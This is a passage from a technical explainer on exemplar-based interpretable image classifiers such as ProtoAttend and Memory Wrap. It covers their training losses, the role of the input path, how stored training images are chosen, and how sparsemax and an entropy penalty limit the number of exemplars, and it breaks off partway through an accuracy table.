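None of these losses requires an exemplar to look like the input. A network that explained every boot with the same few typical boots could have a low loss and perfect label agreement. The sixth principle refers to a "perceptual relation" between the images, but the loss rewards only the right class. Any closer resemblance has to come from the encoder, which tends to give similar images similar queries and keys.

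In Arık and Pfister's examples, the resemblance often goes further. Sandals share long heels or straps with their exemplars, and the exemplars for a picture of fruit tend to show the same fruit from nearly the same angle. Exemplars were harder to interpret, on average, for photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to recognise melanoma. Arık and Pfister suspect that the task is difficult to judge by eye and that the encoder was not accurate enough. Other causes they list are a store with nothing similar in it, classes whose members vary a great deal, and an encoder that relies on features people would not notice. They left measuring the quality of exemplars to future work.

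### Whether the middle term is needed

The evidence for L(0.5) is limited. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks Part 2*, an undated blog review of ProtoAttend, calls the three-part loss redundant and argues that L(0.5) should be enough alone. It points out that the difference between 94.25% and 94.45% comes from one data set and one split into training and test images. On 10,000 test images, this difference is 20 images.

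Another comparison suggests that such differences mean little. In their main results, Arık and Pfister report 94.74% for the encoder with ordinary training, whereas ordinary training reaches 94.28% in the table above. This gap of 0.46 percentage points is larger than any gap among the four losses that produced meaningful exemplars, though the two networks differ slightly in their layers and perhaps in their training settings.

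There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the middle term. The output layer is linear, so the scores at α = 0.5 lie exactly halfway between the scores at α = 0 and α = 1, as in the boot example. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and it follows that

L(0.5) ≤ ½ (L(0) + L(1)).

L(0.5) is small whenever the other two losses are small, so it adds no new requirement, though it can change how strongly each training image influences the network.

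The reverse does not hold, which is an argument against using L(0.5) alone. With two classes, the input's own value might put the right class 10 points ahead while the exemplars put it 4 points behind. The halfway scores then put it 3 points ahead, so L(0.5) is only about 0.05, although the exemplars alone would give the wrong answer. The network trained on L(0.5) alone did not end up like this on Fashion-MNIST, but the loss does not prevent it. L(0) + L(1) penalises such a case, and it is the simplest of the losses that do so throughout training.

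Arık and Pfister regard the last four losses in the table as equally viable. They prefer the three-part loss because its exemplars sometimes looked slightly better to them, not because of its accuracy. In their 2019 preprint, *Attention-Based Prototypical Learning Towards Interpretable, Confident and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, they drew α for the middle term at random between 0.45 and 0.5 at every step, also because the exemplars looked slightly better. In the journal version, they fix α at 0.5. They don't measure the improvement in either version.

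### Reading the published agreement figures

Arık and Pfister report label agreement separately for correct and wrong predictions, and describe the figures as averages within each group. With the three-part loss, label agreement is 0.928 for correct predictions and 0.047 for wrong ones. Taken literally, this means that a wrong prediction has, on average, less than 5% of its weight on images of the class it predicts. That is hard to believe, because the classifier's answer comes from a weighted mix of the stored images' values, and L(0) trains each value to favour its image's own class. The other 95% of the weight should have produced a different answer.

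The figures make sense if both are averages over the whole test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero in the first column and correct ones as zero in the second. In that case the first figure can never exceed the accuracy, and the second can never exceed the error rate. All six rows satisfy both conditions. To get the averages within each group, one then has to divide:

- correct predictions: 0.928 / 0.9445 ≈ 0.98
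- wrong predictions: 0.047 / 0.0555 ≈ 0.85

If this reading is right, the two columns sum to the overall label agreement, which is why the table above adds them. Even wrong predictions would then have about 85% of their weight on the predicted class. Label agreement would still be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but by much less than it appears from the printed figures.

### Which answer counts at test time

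A network trained in this way can base its answer on the input, the exemplars or both, and the explanation is much less useful if the input's own value contributes to the final decision. Arık and Pfister do not explicitly state which α they use for new images, and their pseudo-code covers only training. But they say the linear combination of values determines the final decision, and they count the attention as the only extra computation at test time. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks Part 2* also concludes that the classifier does not need the input's own value after training.

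The agreement figures support the conclusion that α = 1. For the network trained on L(0) alone, the figure for wrong predictions is 0.194. If the predictions had come from the input's own value, only 5.72% would have been wrong, so an average over the whole test set could not have exceeded 0.057. Predictions from the exemplars were wrong 86.87% of the time, which makes 0.194 possible.

At α = 1, the input affects the decision only through its query, which determines the weights. The query has 16 numbers, which must hold everything the classifier uses to tell one picture from another. One question in the blog review is how the query's length affects accuracy and interpretability. Arık and Pfister used a length of 16 on all their data sets and report no comparison with other lengths.

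Because the output layer is linear, errors can also be traced to the exemplars. If the layer scores "boot" above "sneaker" for every exemplar on its own, it does the same for any weighted average of them. When the classifier mistakes a boot for a sneaker, the score for "sneaker" must therefore be at least as high as the score for "boot" on at least one exemplar. That exemplar may be an actual sneaker, a mislabelled picture, or a boot that the network also misclassifies. A person can recognise the first two cases from the pictures and their labels, but to recognise the third they would have to run the exemplar through the output layer by itself.

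### Adding exemplars to a pre-trained network

Training an encoder from scratch on inputs and candidates together takes longer than ordinary training, so it helps to start from an existing encoder. Arık and Pfister did this with Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They took features that a pre-trained ResNet-50 had computed for the photographs and added a layer of 256 units, followed by the usual layers for queries and keys (16 numbers each) and values (64 numbers), and then the output layer. With sparsemax and a very small entropy penalty, the model reached a test accuracy above 91% after 70,000 training steps.

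If the features have the usual length of 2,048 numbers, the new layers contain roughly 550,000 parameters, compared with over 23 million in the ResNet-50. Because the features stay fixed, the large network does not have to run again for every batch of candidates. The accuracy is respectable, but Arık and Pfister give no figure for an ordinary output layer on the same features, so we cannot tell how much deciding from exemplars lowers it.

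In this experiment, the encoder was already finished, but the layers that compute the queries, keys and values were trained with the mixing in place. These layers can rearrange the fixed features until mixtures of them make sense, provided that the features contain enough information to tell the classes apart. The experiment's success is therefore consistent with their warning against adding the mixing to a finished classifier, which concerns classifiers trained without it.

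Arık and Pfister also used the same attention layers and three-part loss with encoders for other kinds of data. For short texts, they replaced the ResNet with a convolutional network that reads one character at a time, and for census records, they used a recurrent network.

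## Giving the output layer the input as well: Memory Wrap

A trained ProtoAttend model classifies an image using only its exemplars, so a feature of the input that no stored image shares can affect the prediction only by changing the exemplars' weights. Memory Wrap gives the output layer the input's own embedding alongside the mix of exemplars. La Rosa and colleagues designed it mainly for small training sets, on the hypothesis that a network with little data learns better if it can use its training images again when it makes a prediction.

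### One prediction, step by step

SVHN is a collection of about 73,000 photographs of house numbers. The task is to read the digit in the centre, sometimes with distracting digits beside it. With MobileNet-v2, a compact image network, as the encoder, Memory Wrap does this as follows:

1. Draw 100 training images at random, about ten of each digit, to serve as the store.
2. Run the input and the stored images through the encoder, which turns each into an embedding of 1,280 numbers.
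3. Compute the cosine similarity between the input's embedding e and each stored embedding m_j.
4. Apply sparsemax to the 100 similarities to get the weights w_j.
5. Average the stored embeddings with these weights: v = Σ_j w_j m_j.
6. Join v to e, which makes a list of 2,560 numbers.
7. Pass this list through a network with one hidden layer of 5,120 units and ten outputs, one for each digit.

Any network that produces an embedding can serve as the encoder. Ideally, each input would have its own random store of 100 images, but a test batch of 500 inputs would then need 50,000 images, so La Rosa and colleagues use one store for the whole batch. Because the result depends on which images are drawn, they repeat each test five times and average the accuracies.

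Although the output network is shallow, with MobileNet-v2 it has 13.2 million parameters, compared with 2.3 million in the encoder and fewer than 13,000 in the layer it replaces. Its parameter count grows with the square of the embedding's length. EfficientNet-B0, another compact encoder, produces only 320 numbers per image, and Memory Wrap increases the model's total from 3.6 to 4.4 million parameters. La Rosa and colleagues suggest shortening long embeddings with an extra linear layer before the module.

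The attention mechanism comes from the Differentiable Neural Computer, a network that reads from and writes to an external memory. That network also compares vectors by cosine similarity but uses softmax, which La Rosa and colleagues replaced with sparsemax. In 2016, Martins and Astudillo had already suggested using sparsemax in networks with an external memory.

### Four differences from ProtoAttend

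| | ProtoAttend | Memory Wrap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Dot product of learned queries and keys | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
| Output layer | Linear | One hidden layer |
| Input path | During training only | During training and at test time |
| Training loss | Three answers per input, plus two optional terms | Ordinary classification loss |

Cosine matching helps explain why Memory Wrap needs no extra loss terms. In Arık and Pfister's system, queries and keys are learned separately, so trousers can attend to boots while boots attend to bags, unless the loss prevents it. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if trousers are close to boots, boots are equally close to trousers, and the output layer receives similar mixes for both classes. To make the loss small, the encoder has to give different classes embeddings that point in different directions. This should keep the exemplars meaningful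 even when the output layer doesn't receive the input. In La Rosa and colleagues' tests of such a version, the network usually assigned the exemplar with the largest weight to the same class as the input.

La Rosa's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, compares cosine similarity with L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings. On small subsets of SVHN, cosine similarity gave higher accuracy in almost every configuration. La Rosa notes that earlier studies found the same but offers no explanation. The scale of the scores may be the reason. Cosines usually differ by much less than 1, but distances between long vectors can differ by more than 1, which is enough for sparsemax to give all the weight to a single image and leave the weights without a gradient.

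La Rosa and colleagues chose a hidden layer because it was more stable at high learning rates. In preliminary tests, a linear output layer worked well only at rates of 0.01 or less, but the usual training recipe for these encoders starts at 0.1, and they wanted to train every version the same way. They acknowledge that a linear layer would make the contributions easier to inspect and might be just as accurate with suitable tuning.

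With a linear layer, the score for a class would be

a · e + Σ_j w_j (b · m_j) + c,

where a, b and c are learned. The first term would show how much of the score came directly from the input, and every exemplar would have a term of its own. A hidden unit adds up numbers from both halves of the list before it applies a nonlinear function, so an exemplar's effect depends on the input and on the other exemplars. Memory Wrap therefore lacks the exact breakdown of the score that ProtoAttend's linear layer provides.

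### Accuracy with few training images and with many

La Rosa and colleagues trained each network on random subsets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images. They repeated this 15 times with new subsets, using the same subsets for every version. The table shows the average accuracy on SVHN with MobileNet-v2. The "exemplars only" version passes v to the output network without e. The last row comes from La Rosa's thesis.

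| Training images | Plain network | Exemplars only | Memory Wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.71% | 60.60% | 66.93% |
| 2,000 | 70.87% | 80.80% | 81.44% |
| 5,000 | 85.52% | 88.77% | 88.68% |
| Full training set | 95.95% | – | 95.63% |

The advantage over the plain network shrinks from 24 percentage points to 3 as the training set grows from 1,000 to 5,000 images, and it disappears with the full set. Accuracy also changed little for the other two encoders that La Rosa trained on the full set, rising from 94.39% to 94.67% for EfficientNet-B0 and falling from 95.70% to 95.49% for ResNet-18. With plenty of data, then, Memory Wrap provides exemplars but has little effect on accuracy.

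Memory Wrap can partly make up for a small training set. ResNet-18 with Memory Wrap reached 77.26% accuracy after training on 2,000 images, close to the 79.03% that the plain network reached with 5,000. La Rosa estimates that Memory Wrap improves data efficiency by about 2.5 times for ResNet-18 and 1.5 times for the other two encoders.

Some of this advantage may come from the training schedule. La Rosa and colleagues trained for 40 passes over the data on SVHN, however small the subset. With 1,000 images, the network therefore processed only 40,000 inputs, compared with 300,000 on CIFAR-10, where training lasted 300 passes. Some plain networks had apparently hardly begun to learn. ResNet-18 averaged 31.84% with 2,000 SVHN images, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Memory Wrap also receives gradients from the stored images in the support, so it may learn faster in a short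 run. La Rosa and colleagues say their settings are not optimal for either version, and a longer or better-tuned run might narrow the gap.

### Other ways to use the stored images

A store of training images can also support a much simpler classifier. La Rosa's thesis compares Memory Wrap with four alternatives on small subsets of SVHN, using the same three encoders. The simplest, k-nearest neighbours, uses the plain network's embeddings and takes a vote among the k closest stored images. Its accuracy was only one or two percentage points below the plain network's, and anyone can check its decisions by counting votes, but it is limited by what the encoder learned. Memory Wrap trains the encoder and learns to use the store at the same time, and it was more accurate in every configuration.

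It also beat the variant in which every image with a non-zero sparsemax weight gets one vote, so that an image with 1% of the weight counts as much as one with 50%. Unscaled cosines can leave many weak matches in the support, and their votes may outnumber those of the good matches.

The two remaining alternatives come from few-shot learning. Matching Networks mix the labels of the stored images, but first pass the embeddings through a recurrent network that takes the whole store into account. Prototypical Networks, which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2017, average the stored embeddings of each class and choose the class whose average is closest to the input. This is another meaning of "prototype". Both did worse than k-nearest neighbours, and Matching Networks did worst.

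La Rosa argues that a recurrent network cannot learn good embeddings from so few images, and that atypical members distort class averages. With ten stored images per class, replacing a typical image with an outlier moves the average by a tenth of the distance between them. Under sparsemax, the same outlier has no influence unless the input resembles it. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the recurrent and class-average methods, though, because their inventors built them to recognise new classes after training on many others, not to learn ten classes from scratch.

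### What the input path contributes

La Rosa and colleagues also tested the exemplars-only version on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger collection that has the same ten classes and adds pictures from ImageNet. The table shows their results averaged over six convolutional encoders: MobileNet-v2, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet, DenseNet and ShuffleNet. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative loss means the exemplars-only version was more accurate.

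| Data set | Training images | Gain of Memory Wrap over the plain network | Loss from removing the input path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1,000 | 21.1 | 11.1 |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

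Removing the input path greatly reduces accuracy only on SVHN with very few training images. The drop is largest for DenseNet, which falls from 73.69% to 40.94% with 1,000 images, below the plain network's 60.93%. With 5,000 images, the average drop is close to zero on all three data sets.

In La Rosa's thesis, by contrast, the input path is crucial on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. La Rosa argues that images of different classes share colours and other features, while images of the same class can look very different. A stealth aircraft, for example, has neither the colours nor the shape of an airliner. The stored images most similar to the input may therefore belong to the wrong class, and the input's embedding helps the network tolerate such mistakes. Backgrounds cause a similar problem. In preliminary tests, random cropping, a common way to vary training images, could lower accuracy because some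 crops contained only background and the network retrieved stored images that matched it.

This argument fits the second-to-last column of the table, where Memory Wrap gains much less on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 than on SVHN. It also fits the results for two encoders not in the table, ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet. With both, the exemplars-only version was less accurate than the plain network. But for the six encoders in the table, removing the input path lowers accuracy less on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 than on SVHN. If shared colours were the main reason for needing the path, the opposite should be true.

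The short training on SVHN may better explain these six. Exemplars help only once the encoder places similar images close together, whereas the input path lets the output network learn from the input from the start. After 40 passes over 1,000 images, the exemplars-only version may still lack good matches.

Removing the input path also shrinks the output network, but this is a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. MobileNet-v2 loses 9.9 million parameters and EfficientNet-B0 only 0.6 million, yet EfficientNet-B0 loses more accuracy with 1,000 SVHN images (7.9 points against 6.3).

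ProtoAttend also suggests that a classifier with enough data can work without an input path. On Fashion-MNIST, it was as accurate using only exemplars as using only the input, but it could draw on a much larger store than Memory Wrap's 100 images. La Rosa and colleagues report that the exemplars-only version of Memory Wrap was sometimes less accurate than the plain network, even after training on a full data set. They suggest that the input's embedding gives the network additional shortcuts. In the thesis, La Rosa gives the example of rare features, which are often absent from a random store of 100 images.

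The loss does not force the network to use the exemplars, and La Rosa lists the input path as one of the design's drawbacks because it remains a source of opacity.

### Later classifiers with some of the same parts

The results above date from 2021 to 2024, and all the encoders were trained from scratch. Later systems adopt parts of the design, and several use large pre-trained encoders, but none of those described here uses sparsemax to weight whole stored images.

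The most similar method without an input path is the Nadaraya-Watson head, named after a classical statistical estimator. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022) describes a classifier that mixes the stored images' labels, as Matching Networks do, so label agreement equals the probability of the predicted class. The weights come from softmax, with a temperature that controls how concentrated they are.

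If this classifier used sparsemax instead of softmax, any training image whose correct label was missing from the support would get probability zero for the correct class, and its cross-entropy loss would be infinite. ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap avoid this because they mix vectors instead of labels and compute the class scores afterwards.

Two systems keep the input path but first retrieve a fixed number of neighbours. *Improving Image Recognition by Retrieving from Web-Scale Image-Text Data* (2023) combines the input's embedding with the k most similar embeddings from an external collection. The images in this collection need no class labels, so a person could look at the retrieved images but could not always compute label agreement. *X-TRA* (2023) works on chest X-rays. It retrieves similar images and radiology reports, runs attention over each group, and joins both results to the input's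 representation, much as Memory Wrap joins v to e. Its retrieval index is trained beforehand, whereas Memory Wrap learns to match and classify images at the same time.

Training can also penalise the use of an input path. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), a language model rebuilds its internal state from a few learned prototypes and a remainder, and the training loss penalises the remainder so that the prototypes account for as much of the state as possible. A similar term in Memory Wrap's loss might discourage the network from bypassing its exemplars.

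Work with large pre-trained encoders has mostly turned to learned prototypes. *Tell me why* (2025) keeps a vision foundation model frozen and compares its patch embeddings with trainable prototypes, again by cosine similarity. A linear layer with only positive weights then adds up the prototypes' contributions to each class.

*ProtoQuant* (2026) shows how limiting such a classifier to a few prototypes can affect its accuracy. With a frozen encoder, accuracy was 87.76% with the full set of prototypes but only 67.21% with ten per class. After pruning and fine-tuning, it was 86.07% with ten per class, probably because a frozen encoder spreads the information needed to tell classes apart over many prototypes and fine-tuning concentrates it. A classifier that selects stored images with a frozen encoder could face the same difficulty, although ProtoAttend's result on animal photographs suggests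 that training a few layers after the encoder can help considerably.

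## Choosing which training images to store, and how many

A training image can become an exemplar only if it is in the store, so the choice of stored images limits what an explanation can show. The designers of ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap chose very different sizes:

| System and data | Stored images in training | Stored images at test time |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoAttend on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
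| ProtoAttend on photographs of fruit and of skin lesions | 256 | 4,096 |
| Memory Wrap on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 | 100 | 100 |

During training, ProtoAttend's store has to fit into the memory of a single graphics processor. This limit matters much less at test time, and Arık and Pfister recommend a store large enough for the model to find reasonable exemplars for every input. On CIFAR-10, they store 32,768 images, about two thirds of the training set.

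### How many images are enough

La Rosa and colleagues varied the size of Memory Wrap's store on small subsets of SVHN. The table shows accuracy averaged over MobileNet-v2, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18, with five runs for each.

| Stored images | 1,000 training images | 2,000 training images | 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.9% | 76.4% | 86.8% |
| 100 | 58.6% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
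| 300 | 58.7% | 78.2% | 87.4% |
| 500 | 59.1% | 78.5% | 87.1% |

Increasing the store from 20 to 100 images helps most. If the ten digits are equally common, a random store of 20 has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing a particular digit, while a store of 100 almost never misses it. Beyond 100, the gains are small and hard to tell from random variation between runs. With 1,000 training images, the standard deviation between ResNet-18's runs was 7 to 12 points.

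Storing more images also slows down training. With 5,000 training images, one pass over the data took EfficientNet-B0 about 9 seconds with 20 stored images and 22 seconds with 500. Its accuracy was only 0.4 points higher with 500.

La Rosa and colleagues had another reason to keep the store small. The stored images come from the same training set as the inputs, so the store may contain a copy of the input itself. With 500 stored images out of 1,000, it does for half the inputs. The network could learn to rely on these copies, which it won't have when it classifies new images. However, the averages in the table show no sign of such harm.

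### Which images to choose

The simplest rule is to draw images at random. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* compares it with three others: drawing equal numbers from each class, drawing from the last training batch, and drawing from the last five batches. The two batch-based rules applied only during training. With 5,000 SVHN images, results under the four rules differed by less than half a percentage point for each of the three encoders.

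La Rosa's explanation is that sparsemax gives zero weight to most of the stored images, so one or two more images of a class help only if they resemble the input. Images from recent batches have an advantage because the network has just learned to recognise them, but this matters less as training progresses, and the input is still new to the updated network. If a random store contains few images of some class, the resulting noise may even keep the network from overfitting.

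The largest difference came from ResNet-18 with 2,000 training images, where random choice gave 74.2% and the last five batches gave 79.6%. The standard deviations were 2.7 and 1.2 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But with 1,000 images, the last five batches did slightly worse than random choice, so there is little reason to prefer them in general.

Balancing the classes matters more when one is rare. The training set of skin lesions has 13,511 benign images and 1,611 melanomas, so a store of 4,096 images chosen at random would hold only about 436 melanomas. Arık and Pfister leave out many of the benign images from both the training batches and the store.

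La Rosa ruled out choosing the stored images nearest to each input during training, because every input would then need its own store. After training, the encoder is fixed, so this objection no longer applies.

### What the store costs

Each training update changes the encoder and makes all earlier embeddings slightly out of date. The encoder therefore has to process the stored images again at each step, and the intermediate results have to stay in memory for the backward pass. A ProtoAttend step on CIFAR-10 encodes 1,152 images, nine times the 128 in an ordinary step.

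Training to convergence took 4.45 times as long as training an ordinary classifier. Arık and Pfister don't explain why the factor is below nine, but one reason may be that some versions needed fewer steps. The version with sparsemax and the entropy penalty trained for 450,000 steps, compared with 940,000 for the ordinary classifier. To shorten training, Arık and Pfister suggest spreading the work over several processors or updating the candidates' embeddings less often.

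Once training ends, the stored keys and values no longer change, so the classifier can reuse them. For a new CIFAR-10 image, it encodes only that image and compares a query of 16 numbers with 32,768 keys. This takes 32,768 × 16, or about 520,000, multiplications, consistent with Arık and Pfister's figure of less than 0.6 million operations for the attention. The ResNet needs orders of magnitude more. With 16 numbers per key and 128 per value, the store takes up about 19 megabytes at four bytes per number, not counting the pictures to be displayed.

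Memory Wrap roughly doubles training time, according to La Rosa and colleagues. Its larger output network increases MobileNet-v2 from 2.3 to 15.4 million parameters, regardless of how many images are stored. At test time, the model is nearly as fast as the plain network if the store is fixed and its embeddings are precomputed. If a store of 100 images changes with every request, the model has to encode all 100 as well as the photograph it is classifying.

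### From ten classes to a thousand

ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Storing ten images per class would require 10,000 images, and Memory Wrap would have to encode all of them at every training step. La Rosa considers this too demanding for most ordinary workstations.

A smaller random store would often contain no images of the input's class. If ProtoAttend drew its usual 1,024 candidates at random from 1,000 equally common classes, this would happen for about 36% of inputs (0.999^1,024). The exemplars would then all come from wrong classes, and training would push the network to reduce its loss using them.

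A frozen encoder avoids the problem because its embeddings never go out of date. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) embedded all the ImageNet training images with the pre-trained encoder DINOv2 and stored the embeddings. Their classifier finds the nearest stored images by cosine similarity and takes a weighted vote among their labels. It reached 83.6% accuracy without further training, compared with 86.3% for a linear output layer trained on the same features.

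The classifier was right for 59% of the test images with one stored image per class. The error fell as the store grew, and it was still falling at about a billion images. Another classifier had generated most of the labels in that store, so a person shown an exemplar from it might see a predicted label rather than a known one. A large store could also make up for a small encoder. The smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, needed the full 1.28 million images to match the 300-million-parameter model with about 70,000.

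A large store also makes the choice of weights more important. Under softmax, accuracy fell as the vote included more neighbours, because distant neighbours received too much weight. When Geirhos and colleagues set each weight to 1/(2 + rank), accuracy levelled off instead. They did not test sparsemax, which would remove distant neighbours entirely.

Later work on frozen features uses similar methods. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tests its encoder on ImageNet with 5 to 100 neighbours, softmax weights and a temperature of 0.07, and reports the result for the best number of neighbours. At this temperature, sparsemax would give all the weight to one image if its similarity to the query were at least 0.07 higher than that of any other. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) fills its store with web material about the target classes, and replaces or expands the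 store to handle new classes.

### Searching a large store without changing the weights

Comparing an input with a million stored images takes time, so Geirhos and colleagues use ScaNN, a program for fast nearest-neighbour search, for their largest stores. A classifier with sparsemax can also use such a program to retrieve the k best matches, then apply sparsemax only to them.

If at least one of the k images gets zero weight, the result is exactly what sparsemax would have given for the whole store. Sparsemax gives an image zero weight when the scores above it exceed its own by too much in total. That total never shrinks further down the list, so once one image gets zero weight, all the images below it do too.

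With the earlier scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, if a search returns the top four images, the fourth gets a weight of zero. Adding the fifth, or any number of images with lower scores, would not change the weights. If the search returns only the top two, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which are wrong because the third image should have received 0.067. Neither weight is zero, which is a sign that more images should be retrieved.

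Softmax doesn't offer this guarantee, because it would have given every omitted image some weight. Even with sparsemax, the search has to rank images by the same score the classifier uses, and a fast approximate search may miss a good match.

### When nothing in the store resembles the input

Sparsemax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so two exemplars with cosine similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 get the same weights as two with 0.9 and 0.8 if the gaps to all the other scores are also the same. A display that shows only weights therefore hides the fact that the first two are poor matches, although a person may notice that the pictures look nothing like the input.

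The raw similarity scores are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs from 64 classes absent from ImageNet had more distant nearest neighbours than ordinary test images did. An interface could show the best score beside the weights and warn the user when it is unusually low. In such a case, Memory Wrap may still produce the right answer through its input path, but the exemplars then explain little of it.

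Adding suitable images is the more lasting fix. When Geirhos and colleagues added images of the 64 new classes to the store, the classifier recognised those classes with about 87% accuracy, and its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

In another test, they stored 50 images for each of 9,999 species of animals and plants, then gradually added images of one new species. With no images of the new species stored, the classifier found the right genus 35.2% of the time, presumably by matching related species. Adding five to ten images substantially improved recognition of the species itself.

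ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap can also store new images of known classes after training. To handle a new class, they would need an additional output because, unlike a vote among labels, their output layers have a fixed list of classes.

### Explanations that change with the draw

If the stored images are chosen at random, the same photograph can get different exemplars each time the store is redrawn. Two random stores of 100 images from the 73,000 in SVHN share 0.14 images on average, so a second explanation will usually consist entirely of new pictures. If each store holds 32,768 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an exemplar from the first has a 66% chance of being in the second, and three exemplars have a 28% chance of all being there.

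The prediction can change as well. La Rosa and colleagues average accuracy over five draws but don't report how much the exemplars change. A developer can check this by classifying the same images with several stores and comparing the predictions, the exemplars' classes and the features the exemplars share with the input. If the exemplars change but all show, say, the same digit in a similar style, the explanation is more stable than comparing file names would suggest.

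Fixing the store makes the explanation repeatable, but the explanation may still depend on which images happened to be drawn. Class averages would be less arbitrary, but an average of embeddings can't be viewed as a photograph. Selecting several typical and less typical images per class, perhaps with the method of Bien and Tibshirani, would keep real pictures and cover more of each class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* recommends a fixed store where good representatives are available and treats random choice as a robust default.

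### Matches by background

Training with random crops can make a network match images by their backgrounds, so the exemplars share a patch of sky or grass with the input but not the object. La Rosa and colleagues therefore used only horizontal flips on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

Arık and Pfister did train with mild random crops. On CIFAR-10 they added a three-pixel border to each image and cropped it back to its original size, which shifts the object by at most three pixels in each direction. This suggests avoiding only crops that can remove the object from the image. Leaving out crops does not prevent background matching if the background predicts the class in the training data.

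### Private and mislabelled images

An exemplar is a real training image, so showing it to a user may reveal a patient's skin lesion or a private photograph. It is safest to store only images that users are allowed to see. La Rosa argues that random stores are, on average, more resistant to privacy attacks, but does not test this. Random stores may be less private when exemplars are displayed, since someone who submits the same photograph repeatedly can see new training images with each draw.

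Deleting an image from the store stops the classifier from showing or weighting it, but does not undo its influence on the encoder. Geirhos and colleagues note that deletion is complete only if the encoder never used the image. They suggest training the encoder on public data and keeping private images in a store on the user's own device.

Wrong labels are easier to find in a classifier that stores its training images than in an ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues classified every ImageNet training image using the others as stored exemplars, and counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong answer. Reducing the weight of the images that did so most often raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%, while removing them raised it only to 83.7%.

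An image can contribute to many errors without being mislabelled, for instance if it shows two objects and its label names only one. In one example, the five nearest neighbours all looked sensible but had four different labels between them. A person should therefore check the flagged images before deleting them. The same count would work for ProtoAttend, although a mislabelled exemplar there may support the right answer and still confuse someone who reads its label.

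## Setting how few exemplars a decision may use, and what that costs in accuracy

With sparsemax, the scores determine how many exemplars a decision uses, so designers need a way to count them and a way to reduce that number.

### Counting exemplars

Suppose a decision has six exemplars with weights 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The running totals are 0.42, 0.67, 0.82, 0.92, 0.97 and 1. The exemplar count is therefore 2 for 50% of the weight, 4 for 90% and 5 for 95%. The 95% count leaves out one of the six images in the support, which contributed only a little. Leaving out small weights lets us compare sparsemax with softmax, whose support is always the whole store.

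Arık and Pfister report the median of each count. If the median is 4, at least half of the decisions need no more than four exemplars. The others could need five or fifty without changing the median, so a developer should also check the longest lists.

### The entropy penalty

To shorten the lists further, Arık and Pfister add the average entropy of the weights to the training loss:

L_sparse = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij + ε).

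Here p_ij is the weight of stored image j for input i, and B is the number of inputs in the batch. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a weight is zero, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The entropy of k equal weights is log k, so e raised to the entropy gives an effective number of exemplars. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have an entropy of about 1.03, or about 2.8 effective exemplars, and the weights (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of about 0.33, or about 1.4 effective exemplars. Entropy reaches its minimum, zero, when one exemplar has all the weight.

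The derivatives show what the penalty does to the scores. With sparsemax, the derivative of the entropy H with respect to the score of an exemplar j in the support is

∂H/∂s_j = (average of log p over the support) − log p_j.

For weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three derivatives are −0.48, 0.04 and 0.44. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the first score, lowers the third and hardly changes the second. This increases the weights of exemplars that already have large ones and pushes small weights to zero.

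With sparsemax, the penalty has the strongest effect on the exemplars with the smallest weights. For weights of (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), its derivative for the third exemplar is 2.59. Softmax multiplies each derivative by the exemplar's weight and gives only 0.04 for the same exemplar. A softmax model may have thousands of exemplars with weights far below 0.01, and the penalty hardly affects each one. This may be why Arık and Pfister got better results from sparsemax than from softmax with a strong penalty.

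The coefficients are only 0.00008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0003 on Fashion-MNIST. Going from 16 equally weighted exemplars to 4 lowers the entropy by log 4, or 1.39, which at λ = 0.00008 lowers the loss by only 0.00011. This is about the cross-entropy of an image when the network assigns 99.99% probability to the correct class. The penalty can therefore shorten the list of exemplars only when the classification loss is almost the same for a long list and a short one. It does shorten the lists, which suggests that many of the exemplars were interchangeable.

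### Accuracy with long and short lists

The table gives test accuracy and the median number of exemplars needed for 50% and 95% of the weight.

| Data set | Version | Accuracy | Exemplars for 50% | Exemplars for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 91.97% | – | – |
| | Softmax | 91.69% | 317 | 1,898 |
| | Sparsemax | 91.44% | 5 | 16 |
| | Sparsemax with penalty | 91.26% | 2 | 4 |
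| Fashion-MNIST | Plain network | 94.74% | – | – |
| | Softmax | 94.42% | 712 | 2,702 |
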